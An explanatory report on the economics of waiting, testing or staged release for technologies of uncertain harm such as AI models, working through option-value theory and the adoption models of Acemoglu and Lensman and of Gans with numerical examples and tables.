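# Waiting or staged release: how to deploy a technology whose harm is uncertain

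## The decision: wait, test on a few, or release

Waiting and staged release are two ways to handle a useful technology that may harm people. Waiting means keeping the technology out of use until there is more evidence. Staged release means letting a limited number of people use it, watching what happens, and then deciding how many more to admit. Economists study the choice as a decision under uncertainty, and many of their tools come from 1970s research on whether to build on wild land.

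Suppose a company has finished training an AI model that finds and repairs faults in software. The model would save programmers a great deal of time. The same skill might let people with no training break into the computers of hospitals and banks, and the company's engineers cannot tell whether this would happen often enough to matter. The company could keep the model on its own servers for a year while researchers study it. It could lend the model to two hundred programmers, or sell access to a thousand firms now and to ten thousand later if nothing goes wrong. Or it could publish the model's files tomorrow for anyone to download.

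A similar question became public in 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, started from that letter and built a small model of how fast a society should adopt AI. He mainly considers three harms: lost jobs, misinformation and attacks on computers. Nobody knows whether they will become serious, while evidence of the benefits is already coming in. Other technologies have posed the same problem. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, recall that scientists once doubted whether asbestos caused cancer, and that physicians in the mid-1980s doubted whether blood products could transmit AIDS.

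### Harm, evidence and the four policies

Economists call harm external when it falls on people other than the firm or user who chose the technology, such as the victims of a break-in that a model made possible. A company that counts only its own revenue ignores this harm. Economists therefore first work out what an imagined planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses would do, and then ask how to get firms to do the same.

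The planner begins with a prior probability, p, that the technology is harmful, based on what people know today. Later a signal may arrive, such as a laboratory result or an accident report. A signal is informative if its probability depends on whether the technology is harmful. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of harm.

Take a prior of 0.2 and a year of laboratory study that would uncover the harm half the time if it exists and would never raise a false alarm. Of a hundred such technologies, twenty are harmful and the study catches ten. Ninety pass, and ten of those are harmful all the same. A clean result thus lowers the probability of harm from 0.2 to 10/90, or about 0.11. If s is the chance that the study reveals the harm when there is harm to find, the general rule is

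updated probability after a clean result = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Gans uses this formula, with other letters. An alarm in his model is always right, and silence is good news that may be mistaken.

Adoption is irreversible when nobody can stop the use of a technology even after people discover its harm. For example, a company cannot recall a model's files once other people have copied them. Gans represents this as a constraint that use in the second period cannot fall below use in the first. He doesn't specify the cause, except to note that people may find it hard to switch back to an older technology.

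Let x be the share of possible use that the planner allows in the first period. Waiting means x = 0 and full release means x = 1. A contained test, which software companies call a beta test, gives a limited group access to look for harm before anyone decides on wide release. Staged release raises x in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. A contained test and the first step of a staged release may involve the same two hundred programmers, but a company that is only testing has not yet decided to release.

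### Why a good bet can be worse than waiting

The central idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that in certain important cases, uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity reduces the activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, which he called the irreversibility effect.

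More than twenty years later Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in its barest form. A planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, now or in a later period, and development is permanent. At the start of the later period the planner learns what each use of the land is worth. With B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods and E for an expected value, the choices are worth

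develop now: B₁(developed) + E[B₂(developed)]

preserve now: B₁(wild) + E[max{B₂(wild), B₂(developed)}]

The "max" is inside the expectation because a planner who has preserved the land picks the better use after learning which one it is. Conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages and picks the better use from those, which gives max{E[B₂(wild)], E[B₂(developed)]} instead. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the larger of two numbers is never below the larger of their averages, so the conventional method can undervalue preservation but never overvalue it. Arrow and Fisher called the shortfall quasi-option value.

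The same argument about developing a technology applies to publishing a model's files. Releasing them now may be the wrong choice even if the expected value is positive, because releasing them later, when more is known, may have a higher expected value.

### The running example

A small numerical example shows how large the effect can be. The set-up follows Gans, the numbers are illustrative, and the results are this report's own calculations. There are two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b = 1 and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d = 4. The planner counts second-period results at nine tenths of their value, a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Since d exceeds b, a planner who knew the technology was harmful would allow no use. A planner who will never learn whether it is harmful should allow use only if b exceeds the expected damage pd, which requires the probability of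 harm p to be below 0.25.

Let p be 0.2. The expected gain from a period of full use is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so an irreversible release now is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. It would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Suppose instead that the planner waits one period and then receives a perfect signal. Four times in five the technology proves harmless, and society enjoys a benefit of 1 in the second period. One time in five it proves harmful, and nobody uses it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, nearly twice that of release, even though waiting gives up an entire period of use. Waiting is worth more because it avoids the loss from a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw. That loss is 3 per period, or 5.7 over both with discounting, and a one-in-five chance of it lowers the expected value of release by 1.14.

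Few signals are perfect, so let the chance of detecting an existing harm be s. With probability ps the alarm sounds, the planner forbids use, and the second period yields nothing. With probability 1 − ps there is no alarm, and a unit of use then yields b minus d times the updated probability. Multiplying that yield by 1 − ps cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule and leaves (1 − ps)b − p(1 − s)d. The planner goes ahead only if this is positive. Hence

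value of waiting = δ × max{0, (1 − ps)b − p(1 − s)d}.

At p = 0.2 the formula reduces to 0.18 + 0.54s. It passes 0.38 when s reaches about 0.37.

| Chance s of detecting an existing harm | Probability of harm after a clean result | Value of waiting | Gain over releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | +0.07 |
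| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.61 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | +0.34 |

*Running example at p = 0.2, irreversible release (own arithmetic).*

A study can therefore be worth a one-period delay even if it is more likely to miss the harm than to find it. If the benefit per period were larger, or the loss in the bad case smaller, the study would need to be better to justify the delay.

### What the information is worth

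A planner who waits gives up the first period's expected gain of 0.20. With probability 0.2s, however, waiting produces an alarm that spares society a second-period loss of 3. After discounting, this expected benefit is worth 0.54s. The planner should therefore wait when 0.54s exceeds 0.20, which means when s is above about 0.37. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit to a project only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

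The literature uses similar names for two quantities in this calculation. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of the information to a planner who has decided to wait, which is 0.54 with a perfect signal. Fisher describes it as a conditional value of information, since only a planner who has kept the choice open can gain it. The option value of waiting is what the planner gains by waiting instead of committing now, which is 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34. It corresponds to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, where a firm that can postpone building a factory has something like a call option on a share, because it has the right to buy an uncertain stream of returns at a fixed price.

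Fisher argues that the environmental and financial measures are formally equivalent. In the running example they differ by 0.20, which is the first-period gain that waiting gives up. Fisher cancels that term in his algebra, which is legitimate only if a planner who expected to learn nothing would also have waited. At p = 0.2, such a planner would release. Fisher is still right that postponement has value only because the planner will learn something, and that the information has value only because the planner can still act on it.

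A signal can therefore be informative but useless for the decision. Suppose a test for harm gives a warning in 30 percent of cases when the technology is harmful and in 24 percent when it is harmless. Starting from 0.2, a warning raises the probability of harm to about 0.24, and no warning lowers it to about 0.19. Both figures are below the 0.25 threshold, so the planner releases the technology whatever the test shows, and waiting for the result only delays the release.

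The same can happen to a planner who starts out pessimistic. At p = 0.4, use has a negative expected value, so the default is to forbid it, and an alarm doesn't change that. A clean result changes the decision only if it lowers the probability of harm below 0.25, which requires an s above 0.5. With s = 0.4, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.29, so use remains forbidden.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) sets out the general theorem behind these cases. One source of signals is more informative than another if it spreads the updated probabilities further apart, as a larger sample or a better procedure does. A decision-maker who chooses well never does worse with the more informative source, whatever their attitude to risk. The extra information is therefore worth zero or more, before subtracting any losses from waiting for it.

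### Neither risk aversion nor a precautionary principle

None of this depends on risk aversion. The planner in the running example adds up expected gains and losses and gives no weight to risk itself. This is easy to miss because economists already used the term "option value" for something else when Arrow and Fisher wrote. Graham-Tomasi traces that earlier concept to Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described an extra value that people attach to keeping a good available when they are unsure of future demand or supply. Later research derived that value from risk aversion, and Fisher notes that it can be negative as well as positive. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, by contrast, applies even to a risk-neutral planner and is never negative. If a planner also dislikes risk, that is a further consideration and needs a separate argument.

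Under the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, as Gollier and colleagues report it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious and irreversible damage. They find this wording devoid of practical content, and ask when ordinary decision theory would support the principle. They compare two economies that face the same risk, one that expects research results and one that doesn't, to see whether the first should cut its use of a suspect substance sooner.

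Society could delay sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, a policy that Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But waiting carries a larger risk into the future, which is a reason to "act then learn" instead. In their model, where damage depends on accumulated use, the prospect of research justifies earlier cuts in use only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here means the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. Because this precautionary effect operates even if people can undo every decision, Gollier and colleagues distinguish it from the irreversibility effect.

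The option-value argument is narrower than the principle and sometimes contradicts it. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and, according to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, an opportunity to learn more. Without that opportunity, s is zero, and the running example gives 0.38 for release and 0.18 for waiting. A planner reasoning from option value would then release the technology and accept a one-in-five chance of permanent damage, while someone who holds a technology back whenever grave harm is possible would still wait. Many people will find the planner's choice hard to accept, but their objection is to the risk itself, which option value does not measure. In richer models, irreversibility does not always favour caution.

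### What the example leaves out

Nothing so far gives the planner a reason to test on a few users or to release in steps. Gans's formula for learning that does not depend on use makes this plain. If the planner releases a share x irreversibly and expands to full use after a clean result, the running example gives

0.18 + 0.54s + x(0.20 − 0.54s).

The value is linear in x, so a partial release is never better than both a full release and no release. The planner should release everything if s is below 0.37 and nothing if s is above it.

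This result assumes that information arrives over time whether or not anyone builds, as in Arrow and Fisher's land problem. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, and Gans calls it lab learning. But some harms might show only once many people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both sources of information in one model. Limiting use today preserves the option of halting later, as in Arrow and Fisher, but it also limits what can be learned from use.

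The example also assumes that release is permanent. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, at least in principle. If it could do so as soon as it discovered harm, and without loss, early release would no longer remove the option that waiting preserves.

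## The case for delay: adopting slowly while evidence accumulates

Many technologies are only partly reversible, because some users can go back to their old methods if something goes wrong and others cannot. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the adoption of such a technology across a whole economy. They conclude that society should adopt it slowly, starting where it can do the least damage. Adoption takes 40 to 60 years in their numerical example. They also find, to their surprise, that a technology that improves faster may deserve a slower introduction.

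### Two technologies and a possible disaster

The economy in the model has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. The old technology produces output Q_O per sector, which grows at rate g_O. The new one produces αQ_N, where Q_N is its quality and α measures how well it suits the sector. Q_N grows at a faster rate, g_N, whether or not anyone uses the new technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology will lead to a disaster with probability p. By "disaster" they mean the moment when the technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and they have in mind disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it happens at a random date, with a chance of λ per year. The technology does no harm before then. Afterwards, every sector that uses it suffers damage of D × Q_N per year, where D differs from sector to sector and the planner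 knows each sector's D in advance.

Damage is proportional to Q_N because the authors expect a more capable technology to do more harm in the wrong hands. For example, a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation.

When the disaster strikes, each sector that uses the new technology has a probability η of being unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. The main results assume that D is at least as large as α, which means that after a disaster the technology's damage is at least as large as its output, so sectors that can give it up do so at once. The planner is risk-neutral and discounts the future at a rate ρ.

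### How the estimated danger falls

In a short interval of length dt, an existing disaster strikes with probability λdt. This is the chance of detection that the running example called s. If the interval passes quietly, the same Bayes' rule therefore gives

updated p = p(1 − λdt) / (1 − pλdt).

Subtracting p from both sides and letting the interval shrink leaves the belief equation

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

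Each quiet year slightly lowers p, the planner's estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful. The estimate falls fastest when p is near one half, where the planner is least sure, and more slowly as p approaches zero. Starting from p = 0.2 with λ = 0.05, the estimate is 0.13 after ten quiet years, 0.08 after twenty, 0.05 after thirty and 0.03 after forty.

Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results stay the same if, instead of a single economy-wide disaster, each sector faces its own disaster and the belief about each one follows this equation.

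### When a sector should switch

Over the same short interval, a sector that uses the new technology instead of the old gains (αQ_N − Q_O)dt in output. But the disaster may strike during that interval, with probability pλdt, and the sector may then be unable to go back, with probability η.

The cost of getting stuck is the difference between two streams of income. A stream that starts at 1 and grows at a rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) today. A sector that returns to the old technology after the disaster is thus worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O), while a stuck sector is worth (α − D)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is negative when D exceeds α. The planner should use the new technology in a sector if

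αQ_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, pλη is the annual probability of a disaster that traps the sector. The first term in the brackets is the old output that a trapped sector permanently loses, and the second is the sector's continuing damage minus what the new technology still produces there.

As quiet years pass, p falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old. Each sector therefore has a single date at which it should switch, and it stays with the new technology unless the disaster comes. Solving the rule for D gives the largest damage that the planner will tolerate at a given moment:

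D* = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − Q_O/Q_N)/(pλη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O)].

Sectors with D below D* use the new technology, and the rest wait. According to the paper's Proposition 1, D* rises with α and with the new technology's lead in quality, and falls with p, λ and g_O. Once any sector has switched, D* also falls with g_N, holding p and the lead fixed.

Firms that bear only part of the damage would switch too early by this standard, and the article studies taxes and a sector restriction as remedies.

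### The published example

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set growth with the old technology at 2 percent, the trend in developed economies, and the discount rate at 4 percent. For growth with the new technology, g_N, they used a 2023 forecast by Michael Chui and colleagues at McKinsey, who expected AI and other automation to add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to growth in the United States. They chose increases of 0.6 and 1.8 points, so g_N is either 2.6 or 3.8 percent.

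The two technologies start with equal quality, and α is 1. Damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05), and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back (η = 0.5). The initial p of 0.2 is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, in order to cover lesser harms as well.

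In year 30, when new growth is 2.6 percent, a sector with D = 2 should switch. In units of the old technology's output that year, the new technology produces 1.20, a gain of 0.20. If the sector got stuck, it would lose 50 units of old output and another 86 in net damage, 136 in all. The chance of that is 0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.0013 per year, so the expected loss is 0.18, slightly less than the gain.

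Repeating this for all sectors gives the share that should be using the new technology if no disaster has occurred. The paper plots only the slowest and fastest of the growth rates below.

| Year | Estimated danger p | New growth 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 3% | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 29% | 40% | 34% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 78% | 92% | 74% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

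*Optimal share of sectors using the new technology, from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula (own arithmetic).*

At 2.6 percent, no sector should adopt the new technology before about year 18, and the last should adopt it around year 43. At 3.8 percent, the first sectors should adopt it around year 9 and the last around year 59.

The path is convex, meaning adoption speeds up over time. At 2.6 percent, 26 percent of all sectors join between years 20 and 30, and almost twice as many join in the next ten years, even though p falls by less in the second decade than in the first. Expected damage is p times D, so a planner who accepts a given level of expected damage can tolerate twice the D when p halves. The threshold therefore depends on 1/p, which rises from 12 to 19 to 31 over those twenty years.

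Proposition 3 makes this general. Once the new technology is ahead, the threshold D* accelerates whenever g_N exceeds g_O by less than a certain bound, and that bound rises without limit as time passes. (The 2023 working paper printed the inequality the wrong way round.)

The shape of the adoption path also depends on how sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors differ in productivity α instead of damage, and consider the simple case where both technologies grow at the same rate. The planner then sets a minimum productivity for using the new technology. When p is small, this minimum falls roughly in line with p, which falls by less every year, so adoption slows as it proceeds and the path becomes concave. The finding that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up therefore applies to economies where a few sectors are much more dangerous than others.

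### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, it produces 1.72 units in year 30, and the sector with D = 2 gains 0.72 from using it, more than three times as much as before. But the loss from getting stuck is now 50 + 858, or 908 units. The expected loss is 1.20, nearly seven times as large as before and greater than the gain, so the sector should wait until about year 37.

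Two things increase the loss. Damage grows with the technology's quality, so a trapped sector loses more every year. And when growth is close to the discount rate, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. A permanent net loss that starts at 1 per year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent, and 500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The benefits of a harmless technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. If g_N rises to ρ, optimal adoption falls to zero.

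Faster growth also has the opposite effect, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, so the first sectors adopt it earlier at 3.8 percent growth than at 2.6 percent. Proposition 2 shows that, for any growth rate, there is a date after which the net effect of slightly faster growth would be less adoption, but it doesn't specify how soon that date comes. In the published example, it comes after about 10 years at 3.8 percent growth and after about 35 years at 3.0 percent. At 2.6 percent it comes after some 250 years, two centuries after every sector has switched (own arithmetic).

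The paper's two plotted curves show the effect at its strongest. As the table shows, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.0 percent speeds up adoption throughout, and the slowdown is severe only when growth comes close to the 4 percent discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the published growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 percent would give 58 and 89 percent adoption in year 30, putting the faster technology well ahead. The surprising result is correct as a theorem, but it only weakly supports the view that policymakers should generally hold back the faster of two technologies.

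The finding also depends on the size of the damage. The working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) summarised it as holding when damages are proportional to the technology's productivity gains. The published abstract adds that the damages must be large.

This condition is needed because a sector with D below α still produces something of value after a disaster, even when it is stuck. Suppose α = 1 and D = 0.5. Being stuck then hurts only until Q_N is twice Q_O, when the damaged new technology produces as much as the old one would. Starting from equal quality, that takes about 116 years if the new technology's quality grows 2.6 percent a year, but only 39 years if it grows 3.8 percent (own arithmetic). Faster growth shortens the period when being stuck hurts, so adoption in such sectors rises with g_N (Proposition 4).

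Some delay can still be worthwhile in that case because it avoids the temporary loss. According to the paper, when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the optimal delay, even if the expected damage is small.

Whether damages grow in proportion to output matters even more than how large they are. The *Online Appendix* reworks the example with damages that start at the same level but stay fixed as the technology improves. Output then eventually outgrows the damage in every sector, faster growth always speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. With new growth of 2.6 percent, about 91 percent of sectors should be using the technology by year 20, compared with 3 percent in the original example (own arithmetic).

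Acemoglu and Lensman reply that many of the conjectured dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, where better systems give attackers better tools. It is less obvious for harms with a natural limit, such as pupils no longer doing their own homework. The article contains no measurements for either kind of harm.

### Where the delay comes from

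In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, gradual adoption limits how many sectors are exposed when the disaster strikes. They give a somewhat different reason for it, writing that it is optimal "because this enables greater learning". But their belief equation contains no term for the number of sectors using the technology, so p falls equally fast whether all of them use it or none, and going slowly teaches the planner nothing extra.

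The right side of the adoption rule, which is 0.54s in the running example, is the expected loss from being unable to withdraw the technology when bad news arrives. But the rule has no term for anything the planner might learn later. Under this rule, two planners who both estimate p at 0.2 today would make the same choice, even if one expects the estimate to fall over the coming decades and the other believes the danger will stay at its present 1 percent per year forever.

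Adoption grows over time mainly because the first planner's estimate of the danger falls, and partly because the new technology gets better. If the danger stayed at 1 percent per year, then in year 40 only 1 percent of sectors would be using a technology with 2.6 percent growth, instead of 78 percent.

The model is less of an argument from option value than it first appears. The planner can withdraw the new technology from any sector at any time before the disaster, so trying it for a year commits nobody to a second year. The planner never does so, because each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. If adoption were permanent from the first day, a disaster would trap every sector using the technology (η = 1), but the rule would otherwise be the same.

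This result would change if the planner could also receive warnings, short of a disaster, that raised p. A planner who could not reverse adoption would then have to allow for future bad news, and might wait even when this year's gain exceeded this year's risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, in which the scale of a technology can never fall, has this effect.

The gradual path also depends on differences between sectors. Within each sector the switch happens all at once, because gains and losses are proportional to use, as in the running example. If all sectors had the same D and α, the planner would wait for years and then switch the entire economy on a single day. The model therefore supports adopting the technology in, for example, translation before banking and banking before the power grid, but it gives no reason to let a few banks try it first.

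### Can society learn about a technology that nobody uses?

The authors say they assumed for simplicity that learning does not depend on use. They call this assumption "not unreasonable", since people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. In the working paper, they also call it a natural benchmark.

A planner can plausibly learn something about the danger before anyone adopts the technology. Researchers can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack before anyone buys it, and foreign or experimental use may also reveal problems. But the example depends heavily on this assumption. With new growth of 2.6 percent, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the planner's estimate of the danger, p, falls from 0.20 to 0.09 in that time. If a year without users or harm provided no evidence, p would still be 0.20 in year 18.

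The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving during those 18 years, although nobody is paying for it. A company that could not sell its product for that long would probably stop developing it, and the loss from delay would then be larger than in the model.

The assumption about learning drew early objections. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about the working paper, suggests that selective early adoption may aid learning. It also gives two other reasons for speed. Rival nations may have less reliable safety procedures, and a central regulator may make the technology riskier, for instance by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Gans built his reply around the point about early adoption, in which people learn about the technology by using it.

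Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society may learn about misuse in general from early adoption, or that a particular sector may learn how to use the technology safely. Early adoption may also increase the risk. They suggest that such effects could justify experiments in a few sectors, but leave the analysis to future research.

### How firm the numbers are

The article describes itself as a first attempt and urges caution in interpreting its conclusions. It stresses that the optimal path depends on a few parameters whose values are highly uncertain. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the path.

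| Change to the published example | New growth 2.6% | New growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% |
| Initial p of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 81% | 33% |
| λ of 0.10 instead of 0.05 | 79% | 32% |
| Every sector gets stuck (η = 1) | 7% | 6% |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 58% | 89% |
| Danger stays at 1% per year | 0% | 3% |
| Damages fixed instead of proportional | 100% | 100% |

*Optimal share of sectors using the new technology in year 30 (own arithmetic; the last row uses the appendix's rule for fixed damages).*

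At 2.6 percent growth, changing only the starting estimate, to the survey's 10 percent, raises adoption in year 30 from 29 to 81 percent. If a disaster is coming, a higher λ brings it sooner, but it also makes each year without a disaster stronger evidence of safety. After thirty such years the second effect is larger, which explains the result for λ. A planner who knew the model's structure but not its parameters could not tell whether most sectors should adopt within thirty years or almost none.

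Another difficulty is that the model requires the discount rate ρ to exceed the growth rate g_N, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite and the planner could not compare policies. With ρ at 4 percent, this excludes much of the forecast from which the authors took their growth rates. The forecast's upper end is 5.6 percent growth, 3.6 points above the 2 percent trend. The model therefore cannot be applied to the most transformative technologies unless the planner discounts the future more heavily.

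Acemoglu and Lensman name several other simplifications in their model. The planner is risk-neutral, although risk aversion can strongly affect the trade-off between growth and disaster. The model leaves out market structure and other laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, even though many misuses of AI depend on them. It also omits choices about how people use the technology. If regulation could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might become optimal.

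The model also omits a common argument for delay, mentioned in the article's introduction, that a slower rollout might give governments time to identify dangers and write suitable rules. In the equations, waiting does not change D or η. If governments or researchers used the time to reduce either, the case for waiting would be stronger than these figures suggest.

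## The case for release: some harms appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner's estimate of the danger falls with every year in which no harm appears, even if nobody has used the technology yet. In Gans's model, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, harm can be discovered only while people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely, so the planner learns nothing from a pause. If the planner can also stop the use of a technology that proves harmful, the best policy is often to release it to everybody at once, sometimes even when the first period of use has a negative expected value.

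### How use reveals harm

The model has two periods. The planner chooses x, the share of possible use to allow in the first period, and chooses again at the start of the second. If the technology is harmful, first-period use reveals the harm with probability x, so allowing a tenth of possible use would reveal it one time in ten, and a full release would always reveal it.

A period without an alarm lowers the probability of harm just as a clean laboratory study does, a rule that Gans sums up as "no news is good news". The calculation is the same, except that x, the share of possible use that took place, replaces the detection chance s. Starting from p = 0.2, a quiet period lowers the probability to 0.11 if half of the possible use took place, and to zero if all of it did. If nobody used the technology, the probability is still 0.2. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) applies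 the same rule to two competing technologies. If everyone adopts one of them and no harm appears, the planner knows that it is safe but has learned nothing about the other.

### When the planner can end use

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. After an alarm the planner ends all use, and the second period yields nothing. Without an alarm, the planner goes on to full use, provided the updated probability is low enough. The expected value of allowing a share x is then

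x(b − pd) + δ[(1 − px)b − p(1 − x)d].

The first term is the expected gain from first-period use. The second is the discounted value of the second period, and it has the same form as the value of waiting for a laboratory result.

In the running example at p = 0.2, this comes to 0.18 + 0.74x. Each extra unit of first-period use adds an expected 0.20 immediately and another 0.54 through better information. The planner should therefore release everything, which yields a value of 0.92, compared with 0.38 for an irreversible release and 0.72 for waiting for a perfect laboratory study.

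A pessimist, meaning a planner with p above 0.25, expects a loss from a period of full use. At p = 0.3, the expected value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But there is a 70% chance that the technology turns out to be harmless, and the planner can then safely use it in the second period. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today, so a full release is worth 0.43 overall, compared with zero for never using the technology. The pessimist should therefore accept the expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

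In general, a full release is worth b − pd + δ(1 − p)b, which is positive if

p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

The cutoff is 0.388 in the running example, compared with 0.25 for a planner who will never learn anything. The January 2024 draft of the article prints d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the cutoff to 0.61, but the draft's own expression for the value of a full release gives d + δb. At p = 0.6, a planner who followed the printed formula would release the technology and lose 1.04 in expectation.

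A partial release is never best here. An optimist gains from every additional unit of use, so has no reason to stop short of full release. For a pessimist, a small release is the worst option, because it brings an expected loss without yielding enough information to change the second-period decision. At p = 0.3, a period with no observed harm leaves the probability of harm above 0.25 unless use exceeds about 22 percent of the possible total. Up to that point, more use only adds to the expected loss. Beyond it, each further unit still adds 0.20 to the expected loss but brings information worth 0.81, so a planner who passes that point should choose full release.

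### When release is permanent

If nobody can end use once it has begun, the planner's second-period choice is only whether to expand. An alarm leaves the share x in place, where it does net damage of d − b per unit, but the planner can still refuse to admit anyone else. Provided that a quiet period leads to full use, the expected value is

(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is what the planner would expect from a share x of use now and full use later, without any learning. The second is the value of the information. An alarm sounds with probability px and saves d − b on each unit of the share 1 − x that the planner has not yet allowed. The product x(1 − x) is zero if the planner releases nothing, and so learns nothing, or releases everything, and so learns too late to act.

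Information is therefore worth most at x = 1/2. The planner goes above one half if use has a positive expected value and below it if the expected value is negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 1/2 + (b − pd) / (2δp(d − b)).

At p = 0.2 the best share is about 0.69. The numerator printed in the January 2024 draft does not maximise this value and would give a share of 0.94.

The formula gives x = 1 when p falls to b/[(1 + δ)d − δb], or 0.149. Below that probability, the planner should release everything, because the harm is so unlikely that holding back part of the use loses more than the information saves.

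There is also a probability above which the planner should release nothing. The draft puts it at (1 + 2δ)b/[(1 + δ)d + δb], which is 0.329 in the running example. At that probability, the planner would be only just willing to expand after a quiet period. But the gain from expanding must also offset the expected loss in the first period, and the draft doesn't compare the whole plan with never adopting the technology. At p = 0.3, the formula gives a 38 percent release, which has an expected loss of 0.07. Making the comparison lowers the cutoff to about 0.286.

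| Probability of harm p | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% (1.14) | 100% (1.41) | 100% (1.14) |
| 0.20 | 100% (0.38) | 100% (0.92) | 69% (0.43) |
| 0.27 | 0% (0) | 100% (0.58) | 45% (0.07) |
| 0.30 | 0% (0) | 100% (0.43) | 0% (0) |
| 0.40 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

*Best first-period share in the running example, with its expected value in brackets (own arithmetic).*

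At p = 0.2, permanence lowers the value of the best policy from 0.92 to 0.43, a loss of almost half of what a harmless technology would yield in one period. The information from a permanent release adds only 0.05 to the 0.38 that the planner could get without learning anything. A laboratory study would do better than the 69 percent release if the study had more than a 47 percent chance of finding an existing harm.

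### Use or laboratory

Gans then compares learning from use with learning in the lab. For each, he asks whether a planner who can learn this way has reason to adopt more or less in the first period than one who will never learn anything.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | More | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

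*Effect of learning on first-period adoption (Gans).*

If adoption is reversible and evidence about harm comes only from laboratory research, the planner's first-period decision does not affect what they will know or can do in the second. An optimistic planner therefore releases the technology at once and withdraws it if the research finds harm, while a pessimistic planner waits one period for the result. Both would make the same first-period choices without that research.

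When adoption is permanent and learning comes from use, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner release less and a pessimistic planner release more. Without learning, an optimist at p = 0.2 would release everything. With learning, the optimist holds back 31 percent, because the news may be bad and whatever is still unused can stay unused. A pessimist at p = 0.27 would release nothing without learning but releases 45 percent with it, in the hope of good news that would justify full use later. Gans suggests that over more than two periods a pessimist might start at a low level and expect several rounds of observation before expanding, in effect accepting early losses in order to learn.

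An optimist also becomes more cautious when adoption is permanent and learning comes from the laboratory. In that case, if the laboratory research is good enough, the optimist has a reason to hold back the whole technology instead of only part of it.

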